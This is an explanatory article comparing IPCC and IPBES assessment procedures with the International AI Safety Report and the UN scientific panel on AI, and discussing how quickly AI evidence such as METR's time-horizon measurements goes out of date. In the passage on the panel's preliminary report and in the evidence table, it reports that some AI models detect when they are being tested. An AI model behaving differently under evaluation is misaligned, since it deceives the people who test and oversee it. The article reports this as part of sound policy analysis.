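# What scientific assessments of AI can learn from the IPCC and IPBES

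## What are the IPCC and IPBES, and how do they produce a report?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an international body that assesses published research on climate change for governments. Its counterpart for research on nature is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and IPBES followed in 2012. According to IISD, a policy institute that reports on environmental negotiations, IPBES was modelled on the IPCC and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an earlier study of the world's ecosystems. Both bodies recruit scientists to read existing research and judge how far to trust it and what it means for policy, but neither does original research.

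The IPCC in particular has become a model for other panels. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), written for the designers of a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance (AMR), notes that people designing panels on chemical pollution and artificial intelligence have also looked to the IPCC. These designers would mostly be copying its procedures, which determine who chooses the authors, who reads the drafts, and who makes the final decision.

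### What a scientific assessment is

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge what existing research shows on questions that matter for policy, without doing new experiments. Someone writing a literature review for a journal uses the same material, but picks the question and summarises what the studies found. Experts writing an assessment work on questions that governments have agreed. In its guide for authors, IPBES asks them to not only summarise the studies but judge how much confidence each finding deserves and how much it matters for policy.

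An IPCC or IPBES report has hundreds of authors and reviewers and serves well over a hundred governments, some with opposed interests. Its authors are not allowed to recommend policies. An expert committee that advises a minister, by contrast, is usually small, serves only that minister and is expected to recommend something.

A regulator's finding differs again, because it has legal force. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which obliged it to set emission standards for new vehicles. The agency made the decision itself, but relied heavily on IPCC reports for the science. As part of its defence of the finding, it reprinted the panel's rules for producing reports, under the title *IPCC Principles and Procedures*, in an appendix to its answers to public comments.

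*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), a paper addressed to the leading AI research conference, distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus on it. The IPCC leaves generating evidence to others. It does the synthesis and the consensus-forming in the same documents, which largely explains why its process is so elaborate.

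### Who belongs, who pays and who does the work

Any member country of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part in the IPCC. Hughes and colleagues counted 195 member governments in October 2025. Their delegates meet twice a year in the plenary, which decides what reports to write, agrees the outlines, elects the leadership and approves the summaries. The plenary works by consensus, but governments that still disagree about a report at the end can have their views explained and recorded (IPCC, 2013).

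An elected bureau runs the work between plenaries. The IPCC has three working groups, on the physical science of climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, lead each group with a regionally balanced team of six to eight colleagues. IPBES, which has about 150 member governments, divides the leadership between a bureau, which handles policy and administration, and a Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the science and selects the authors.

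The IPCC and IPBES have few paid staff. The IPCC's secretariat in Geneva has 15, who organise meetings and handle the money but have no direct part in the reports. Four technical support units of five to ten people each coordinate authors, manage review comments and keep the reports on schedule. By that count, about 35 to 55 paid staff supported the 743 authors and review editors whom the IPCC recruited for the three main volumes of its sixth assessment cycle. IPBES normally assigns each assessment a smaller unit with a couple of staff.

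Governments make voluntary contributions to an IPCC trust fund, to which UN bodies also contribute. The fund pays for translation, publication, and the travel of delegates and authors from poorer countries. IPBES has a similar fund. The government of the developed-country co-chair pays for each IPCC support unit separately and usually hosts it. Hughes and colleagues argue that this affects the science because the host institution's ideas and research networks have historically dominated the report.

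The authors work unpaid. IPBES asks for 15% of a lead author's working time, 20% of a coordinating lead author's (who runs a chapter) and 25 to 30% of an assessment co-chair's. Over the usual three years, a lead author gives more than five months of full-time work, and a co-chair nine months or more. Their employers bear the cost of that time. Universities and government laboratories in rich countries often do so willingly, which is one reason their staff find it easier to take part. This arrangement keeps the assessment cheap and means that no government pays authors specifically for their assessment work, but it also limits how much they can be asked to write and how quickly.

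### One report, stage by stage

For example, the full sequence took four years and three months for the IPCC's sixth-cycle volume on the physical science of climate, which Working Group I published in August 2021.

It began with a scoping meeting on 1–5 May 2017, according to Skea's *Building on the IPCC Special Reports*. Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate experts for such a meeting, and those who attend draft an outline. The plenary approved this outline in Montreal that September. Governments treat the outline as their first chance to shape the content. *Governmental Approval*, a study of how they use that chance, describes how oil-producing countries resisted terms such as "fossil fuel". Once the outline is approved, the authors work on their own until the second draft.

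The call for authors went out on 15 September 2017, and the bureaux of the three working groups selected them on 29–30 January 2018, under rules on regional and gender balance. For Working Group I, the IPCC lists 234 people from 64 countries: 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors. Of these 234, 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, 28% were women, and 63% had never worked on an IPCC report before. Lead authors can bring in contributing authors, who supply a figure or a few paragraphs on a narrow subject.

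Under the IPCC (2018) timetable, the authors were to meet in late June 2018 and submit a draft for internal review by mid-October. The first draft for outside reviewers was due in April 2019, and three rounds of outside comment followed.

| Draft | Review period | Who comments | What they check | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order draft | 29 April–23 June 2019 | Experts | Accuracy, completeness and balance of the chapters | 23,462 |
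| Second order draft, with a first draft of the summary for policymakers | 2 March–5 June 2020 | Experts and governments | The revised chapters, and the summary alongside them | 51,387 |
| Final draft | 26 April–20 June 2021 (as planned) | Governments | The revised summary, before the approval session | 3,158 |

The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) gives these counts. Most of the scientific checking happens in the first two rounds. In the last round, governments mainly prepare their positions on the summary, the short document at the front of the report whose wording they will have to agree on. Each government submits one combined set of comments and decides for itself how to prepare it. The US, for example, invited outside experts to contribute through the Department of State's *Call for Expert Reviewers To Submit Comments* (2020).

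According to IPCC figures, 1,891 individual experts took part in the review, but only 47 governments did, about a quarter of the membership. The 78,000 comments come to nearly 400 for each of the 198 people who were drafting chapters. The authors have to respond in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and responses once the report is final. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023), on the working group's later survey of its authors, has separate headings for the growing workload and the expanding literature.

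Each chapter has two to four review editors, who check that the authors deal with the comments properly and may not write or review the text they oversee. Leclerc's *Procedures* traces the role to a dispute in 1996, when several American scientists, their criticism amplified by an industry lobby, accused lead authors of breaking the rules and playing down sceptical views. The IPCC created review editors in response, to ensure that reviewers got a hearing and that real controversies showed up in the text. Leclerc sees a pattern in which the panel responds to attacks on its science by tightening its procedures. Much of the IPCC's process therefore comes from particular disputes about climate, and a body in another field might not need all of it.

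Because of the pandemic, the IPCC (2020) extended the second review by almost six weeks and moved the approval session from April to July 2021. Even so, the three review periods add up to only about 30 weeks. Writing and revising took much more of the time. The authors had nine months between the close of the second review and the deadline for the final chapters.

The approval session was held online for the first time, from 26 July to 6 August 2021, and the report came out on 9 August. The plenary approves the summary, here about 30 pages, line by line with authors present, but it only accepts the chapters. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), acceptance means that governments agree the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated its sentences. The chapters run to some 2,500 pages by the IPCC's own count, which makes line-by-line debate impractical. The IPCC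 says they draw on over 14,000 studies. Chavelli's *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6* counted 18,030 entries in the reference lists, or 13,487 after removing duplicates between chapters.

Working Group I's volume was one of three. The synthesis report that draws them together did not appear until March 2023.

### The IPBES global assessment of 2019

IPBES published its first global assessment of the state of nature in May 2019. According to Wikispore's wiki entry *The Intergovernmental Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES)*, work began in March 2016 and involved 145 authors, 12 overseers from the bureau and the expert panel, and a two-person support unit. All but the support unit were volunteers.

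IPBES produces a report in much the same way as the IPCC. A plenary agrees the scoping document paragraph by paragraph. Experts review the first draft for six to eight weeks, then governments and experts review the second draft and the summary for another eight weeks. Finally, a plenary approves the summary line by line and accepts the chapters. Leclerc calls the IPBES rules clearly modelled on the IPCC's. The timing is also similar. From the plenary's go-ahead to publication, the IPBES report took a little over three years and the climate volume took just under four, including a pandemic delay of more than three months.

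The more important differences are in who oversees the science and what evidence is used. In the IPCC, the co-chairs who lead the science also chair the session in which governments negotiate the summary, while IPBES has a separate panel for scientific oversight. The IPCC tells authors to give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists, though they may use government and industry reports if they check the quality themselves. IPBES also uses both scientific papers and such "grey" sources, but it treats the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities as a source in its own right. This knowledge may be the best record available for species and landscapes that no scientist has monitored for long.

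IPBES also produced its assessment as one volume, whereas the IPCC divides its subject among three working groups that must coordinate. IPBES reserves places on chapter teams for early-career fellows and trains them. It wrote a fast-track procedure into its rules early on, which Leclerc thinks makes it more responsive than the IPCC.

Reports are slow partly for administrative reasons. IPBES authors must submit their final draft 12 weeks before the plenary so that there is time to edit it and translate the summary into the six official UN languages. A body that wants government approval cannot easily cut those weeks, because delegates need to be able to read a text they will agree line by line.

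### Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive

The IPCC calls its work "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", and IPBES similarly defines a summary for policymakers as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. In practice, authors may say how far emissions would have to fall to hold warming to a given level, and may compare the costs of ways to achieve this, but they may not say that governments ought to aim for that level.

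The IPCC did not always follow this rule. During its first cycle, from 1988 to 1990, one working group openly debated policy alternatives. Some developing countries objected, wary of climate policy being made in a body where experts from rich countries outnumbered their own. According to Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, the UN moved the bargaining into a separate negotiating committee in 1990, and the IPCC came to define itself as the scientific body. The rule therefore began partly as a settlement about who gets to decide policy, and it is easier to understand that way than as a theory about facts and values.

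The line between informing policy and prescribing it is hard to hold, as Mahony shows with the "burning embers" diagram. The third assessment report, in 2001, used coloured bars that shaded gradually to show how risks grow as the planet warms. The diagram was meant to help governments decide for themselves what counts as "dangerous" interference with the climate, a phrase from the UN climate treaty. A reviewer for the US government thought that even implying the science could inform this judgement came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram showed danger starting far too late. In the next cycle, a US reviewer found the chapter close to "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with the 2°C limit, which was gaining political support. At the fifth cycle's approval plenary, the UK, supported by Slovenia, proposed deleting the dotted lines at 1.5°C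 and 2°C from a later version of the diagram so that it would look neutral.

Some critics go further and argue that neutrality is impossible. Their best example is bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Many of the emission pathways in the fifth report met temperature targets by assuming large-scale use of this technology, although it was unproven at that scale. Nobody at the IPCC recommended it, but it has since appeared in national policy scenarios. The critics think this happened because an option that appears in authoritative scenarios starts to look indispensable, while options the models leave out are overlooked.

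The critics seem right that choosing what to model is in a way political, but the rule against recommending policies is still useful. It gives governments that disagree about policy a reason to stay in the same process, and it gives authors grounds to refuse requests to endorse a goal. A body that recommended policies would need another way to do both.

### What makes an assessment good

People who study such bodies usually judge them by credibility, relevance and legitimacy. An assessment is credible if specialists regard its findings as sound, relevant if it answers questions that decision-makers face, and legitimate if the people affected by its conclusions regard the process as fair and open to them. The IPCC's first chairman was concerned with legitimacy when he warned that many countries, especially developing ones, would not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers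 had no part.

Most of the stages above serve one of these properties. Expert review and review editors support credibility, government-approved outlines support relevance, and regional balance and open nominations support legitimacy. Some stages serve two at once, and some strengthen one but weaken another. In its 2007 report, the IPCC left out the more extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were too uncertain, which protected the report's credibility but made it less relevant. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues, whose objection Mahony reports, thought this a disservice to policymakers, since people planning a city's coastal defences want to know about an unlikely rise of several metres.

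An assessment of AI has to treat timeliness as a fourth property, separate from relevance. Timeliness is often treated as part of relevance, which has been tolerable for climate and biodiversity because the main findings of one cycle have mostly held up into the next. Nearly everything that gives an assessment the other three properties takes time: the eight-week reviews, the written answers to 78,000 comments, the translation, and the reliance on volunteers who can spare one day a week. If an assessment of AI followed the timetable of the 2021 climate volume and came out in December 2026, it would have held its scoping meeting in the late summer of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

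## Who produces scientific assessments of AI today?

Two international bodies now assess AI research for governments, and both work much faster than the IPCC. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report), which was first published in full in January 2025. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in February 2026, and the panel published its first report less than five months later.

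### From an "IPCC for AI" to two bodies

Calls for an "IPCC for AI" multiplied in 2023, as governments reacted to ChatGPT. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that AI needed a body similar to the IPCC. A month later, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the same case in the *Financial Times*. Governments acted on the idea both through a summit and through the UN.

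In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair an assessment of the science. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice.

The UN took longer. Its Secretary-General convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, and according to Minkara (2026), its members spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI. They concluded that these discussions needed a factual, scientific basis, and in 2024 proposed a scientific panel and an accompanying global forum. Governments committed to both that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. They took almost another year to settle the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment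 and functioning* (2025), known as resolution 79/325, which they adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The UK had an interim report about six months after commissioning it, while the UN took nearly three years to go from an advisory body to a first report. The UK could move quickly because it only had to satisfy the countries it had invited, whereas the UN needed terms its whole membership would accept.

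### The AI Safety Report

Bengio has more formal power over his report than any one person has at the IPCC. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, gives the chair the power to decide the scope, appoint the writers and have the final say on the content, down to the wording. As at the IPCC, the writers must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations. Because the field develops so fast, the rules on sources are looser, and writers may use high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed.

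Governments take part in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member. The panel has to meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, and its members see a near-final draft. The chair is supposed to seek consensus among them but decides alone if that fails. Members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. IPCC delegates have much more power, because the summary of an IPCC report needs their approval.

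The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries with nominees on the panel, including China but not the United States.

The second edition had a small writing team of 33 people besides Bengio, made up of two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. By comparison, 198 people drafted the IPCC's 2021 climate volume. Most of the 33 work at universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups, and none lists a developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) as an employer. Another 24 senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, comment on the text.

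Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. The team then combines the chapters into one draft, which goes to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers for the second edition came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate". Unlike the IPCC's rules, theirs do not require them to answer comments in writing or to publish them. This must save much time, but outsiders cannot check which objections the team rejected, or why.

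Fourteen people run the secretariat, about as many as work at the IPCC's office in Geneva. Nine are at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five are at Mila, the research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. They are more involved in producing the text than the IPCC's secretariat is. They help recruit the writers, collate the advisory panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits.

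The first full report was planned for the last quarter of 2024 and came out on 29 January 2025, about a month late. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025 and lasted until July, which left about seven months for writing, review and production before publication in February 2026. For the IPCC's 2021 climate volume, the three review periods alone took about seven months in total.

Each version came out around the time of an international AI summit: Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The summits give the team a firm deadline and a ready audience of ministers. They also determine the publication date, largely regardless of whether important evidence is about to arrive.

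The second edition is narrower than the first, which also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues focused on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN AI Panel's work. The main text is still about 150 pages long and covers what general-purpose AI can do and may be able to do by 2030, the risks from misuse, malfunction and wider social disruption, and the methods for managing them.

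Bengio and colleagues say they aim to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may lock in measures that do not work, but serious harm may occur if they wait for strong evidence. Climate policy faces this dilemma too, but it is more acute for AI because a new model can change the situation within months.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has no permanent secretariat. UK ministers promised in the government's announcement of the report to keep providing one until the participating countries agree on a long-term international secretariat. The 2024 rules set no timetable for later editions and only asked the secretariat to explore options. The series therefore depends on the goodwill of the UK and its partners, whereas the IPCC has a standing budget and a plenary that plans each cycle years ahead.

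### The UN AI Panel

The UN AI Panel has a firmer legal basis. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the panel must produce an annual report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Like IPCC and IPBES reports, it may not prescribe policy. The panel may also publish thematic briefs, which are short reports on one issue. It may set up working groups, consult outside experts informally and update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

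Resolution 79/325 limits all this work to "the non-military domain", so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons or the use of AI by armed forces. The restriction probably made the resolution easier to adopt without a vote. But it is hard to apply to a general-purpose technology, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both criminals and armies. The principles for the AI Safety Report contain no such restriction and leave the scope to the chair.

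The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups, with at most two members of any nationality. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Secretary-General picked them from over 2,600 applicants and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two. They serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029 and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

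In the IPCC's terms, the 40 members are both the bureau and the authors. They choose their own topics, elect their own leaders and answer for the text. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution Count* explains that the resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The IPCC has the same rule for its working groups.

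No government or UN official has to approve what the panel writes. Some proposals for its design would have given other bodies more influence. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended working groups that would report twice a year and a separate advisory council with the right to review the annual report.

The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the first report. They answered to the panel for the report's content and to the university for administrative matters, an arrangement meant to keep UN managers out of the science.

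Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, provided the funding and in-kind support for the first report, whereas governments and UN bodies fund the IPCC. The private money has already drawn criticism. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses.

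### The preliminary report of July 2026

The panel released its report on 1 July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. In that time its members met once in person, for three days in Madrid in April, and over 60 times online. The General Assembly had in effect set their deadline, because the panel must present its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July.

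The website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had described the panel's first publication as an annual report, but the members called it preliminary. In its press release, the panel promised a first comprehensive report for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). "Preliminary" seems accurate, since 40 people wrote the report in four months and most of them presumably had other jobs.

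The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has 58 pages, including the references, and covers seven domains:

- the science of AI, recent advances and where they may lead
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, infrastructure and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
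- the management, governance and reliability of AI

The panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. One reason it gives is that the companies that build frontier models also design most of the models' safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results those companies choose to share. The panel adds that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

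The panel worked quickly enough to describe models that were still current. The newest entries in the reference list date from late May 2026, about five weeks before publication, a far shorter gap than in any IPCC report.

It also had drawbacks. The reference list has 386 entries to cover seven domains, compared with more than 13,000 entries in the 2021 climate volume. The panel describes its meetings in some detail but mentions no round of outside review, and it schedules wider consultation with external experts for after publication. There are also small signs of haste. The reference list includes the AI Safety Report twice, and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous". At launch the summary was available in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

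A round of review might have caught at least one problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, which leaves out the people who develop and train them. Salvaggio concedes that the panel elsewhere attributes most harm to decisions about design and deployment. The objection still matters because governments copy definitions from documents like the panel's into their laws.

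The panel says openly what it could not conclude. On jobs, for instance, it cites US data showing that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, and draws no general conclusion about the labour market.

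It is similarly cautious about the economy as a whole. AI speeds up many individual tasks, but economists disagree about whether this will lead to faster growth, mostly because they make different assumptions about how widely firms will adopt AI and what new kinds of work will appear.

The panel accepts that AI is lowering the level of expertise a person needs for biological and chemical weapons, but says the size of the risk is poorly understood. It treats the military aspects of the subject as outside its mandate. It also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found little evidence on whether they work. The remaining gaps concern AI's environmental harms, its supply chain, and its long-term effects on individuals and societies, which researchers have measured at single points in time but not tracked as they build up.

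More time would not have let the panel fill some of these gaps, because the necessary studies do not exist. Others, such as the thin coverage of some domains, may shrink in the 2027 report. The preliminary report does not clearly separate the two kinds, which makes it harder for governments to know where to fund new research.

### The calendar to 2027

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together UN member states, companies, researchers and civil society, but it cannot make rules. The panel's report was available only five days before the first session, so few delegations can have studied it closely. IPBES authors, by comparison, must hand in their final draft 12 weeks before governments meet.

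The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes a more ambitious task for it. In October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the Dialogue. They must also lead talks among governments on shared priorities for AI governance, and the results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The panel's next report should therefore matter more than the first, and the members have about ten months between the two.

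The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published two thematic briefs. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) introduced the first, which came out in September. The second, on how countries can build up their ability to use AI, followed in November, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

### The four bodies side by side

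| | IPCC | IPBES | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate change, its impacts and possible responses | Biodiversity and what people gain from nature | Capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Origin | Two UN bodies, 1988 | Governments, 2012 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
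| Size | 195 governments; 743 authors and review editors in the sixth cycle's main volumes | About 150 governments; 145 authors for the 2019 global assessment | Chair and 33 writers; advisers from 29 countries and three organisations (2026) | 40 members |
| Cycle length | About four years for one volume; nearly eight for the whole sixth cycle | About three years for an assessment | About one year | One year; four months for the first report |
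| Role of governments | Agree the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line | Agree the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Outputs | Three volumes and a synthesis report each cycle; special reports | Global and other assessments, some on a fast track | Full reports, with short key updates in between | Annual reports and thematic briefs |

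The largest difference is the role of governments. They help decide the content of the summary at the IPCC and IPBES, while in the two AI bodies they mostly influence who is chosen and have no say in the final wording.

This makes a yearly report possible, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings. Both AI reports include disclaimers to that effect. A minister who dislikes a conclusion can treat it as the opinion of some experts, which is harder if the minister's own delegation approved it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to be credible. The AI bodies have so far given more weight to scientists' independence.

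The AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel are also less separate than the table suggests. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two of the senior advisers to the 2026 report, sit on the panel. The panel's preliminary report relies on the AI Safety Report for several important points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance about the safety of frontier models depends largely on the goodwill of their developers. Agreement between the two reports on these points is therefore not independent confirmation.

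## How does evidence about AI differ from evidence about climate and biodiversity?

An assessment body can shorten its own procedures, but it can only assess the research that exists. Climate scientists, ecologists and AI researchers produce quite different evidence.

| | Climate | Biodiversity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the object changes | Over years and decades | Mostly over years and decades, though people can clear a forest in a season | Over months |
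| Who holds the data | Mostly public bodies and universities | Museums, universities, volunteers, indigenous and local communities | To a large extent, the companies that build the models |
| Peer review | Covers most of the literature | Covers most of the scientific literature, but not local knowledge | Often comes late or never; much work appears as preprints, company reports and web posts |
| Reaction to measurement | None from the atmosphere | Slight, as when animals avoid observers | Developers train models towards tests, and some models recognise them |

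### How quickly an indicator goes out of date

Some AI indicators grow exponentially, so the error from using old evidence is easy to calculate. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, someone relying on evidence *L* months old will underestimate it by a factor of 2^(L/d). The lag *L* includes the months spent on drafting and review and the months a finished report stays in use before the next one replaces it.

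The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, task length would grow by a factor of about 3 to 8 during a lag of 12 months, and by a factor of about 11 to 64 during a lag of 24 months.

METR, a nonprofit in California that tests frontier models, publishes a well-known series of this kind. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The agent's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve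 crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent needs.

The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision from January, estimates it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last estimate, just under three months, is shorter than the UN panel's range, though it is based on fewer models.

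For comparison, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air is roughly 425 parts per million, and in most recent years it has risen by two or three parts per million, or about 0.6%. At that rate it would take more than a century to double.

| Indicator | Doubling time | Factor after 12 months | Factor after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, slow end of the UN panel's range | 7 months | 3.3 | 11 |
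| Task length, fast end of the UN panel's range | 4 months | 8 | 64 |
| Task length, METR's estimate since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | about 300 |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | over 100 years | 1.006 | 1.012 |

METR's own figures allow a rough check of the formula. METR added OpenAI's o3 to its chart in April 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December. On the revised tasks, o3 has a time horizon of 121 minutes (confidence interval 74 to 201) and Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes (170 to 729). Anyone still using o3's figure in December would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of 2.6. The formula predicts a factor between 2.2 and 4 over eight months. The true factor could be quite different, because the confidence intervals overlap.

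The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the estimates for individual models. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ageing formula needs only the doubling time, so such an error would affect it less than a statement about what a given model can do.

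The indicator is weakest for the newest models. In January, METR had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November update, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. An assessor may therefore find that the latest reliable figure is for a model that its developer has already replaced.

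### Why the factor does not measure risk

If the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, has grown eightfold since the evidence was gathered, the risk has not necessarily grown eightfold. The time horizon is also an uneven measure of capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

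The tasks are also better defined than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that agents do substantially worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work.

Risk also depends on many factors besides capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that assessors have to trace the paths by which a hazard leads to harm and then estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Suppose an attack requires both software skill and scarce laboratory equipment. Doubling software skill again may add almost nothing to the risk if attackers can't get the equipment, but a small gain could add a great deal if skill is the only thing they lack.

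### What ages slowly

Much AI research stays useful for years, especially work on mechanisms. For instance, the UN panel explains that language models learn to predict patterns in data, which makes fluent text easier for them to produce than factual text. This helps explain why successive generations of models make errors, even if the error rate in any one study is soon out of date.

Methods can also stay in use as models change. METR still uses the approach it published in March 2025, although it has since changed the tasks and rerun many of the models. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from a much older method, used in a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Engineers broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined them. Jackson and colleagues warn that this method assumes people can list in advance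 the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose AI model.

Findings about institutions probably change the slowest. The UN panel reports that access to AI tools brings unequal benefits unless countries also invest in data, skills and infrastructure. A new model does little to change that. Assessors could review slow-changing findings like this every few years and focus their annual work on the indicators. They would still have to watch for exceptions, since a new training method can overturn an accepted account of how models work.

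### Who holds the evidence

Weather services, space agencies and universities collect most climate data and share it, and climate modellers put the output of their simulations online. A scientist who doubts an IPCC finding can usually get the data behind it. Biodiversity data has larger gaps, because many species and places lack long-term monitoring. Ecologists sometimes withhold the location of a rare species to protect it from poachers, but they seldom have a commercial reason for secrecy.

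AI companies hold the test results for unreleased models, the training records and the logs of what their models do inside the company. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests on unreleased models because they cannot use those models.

Some companies now let outsiders see part of this material. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the report notes.

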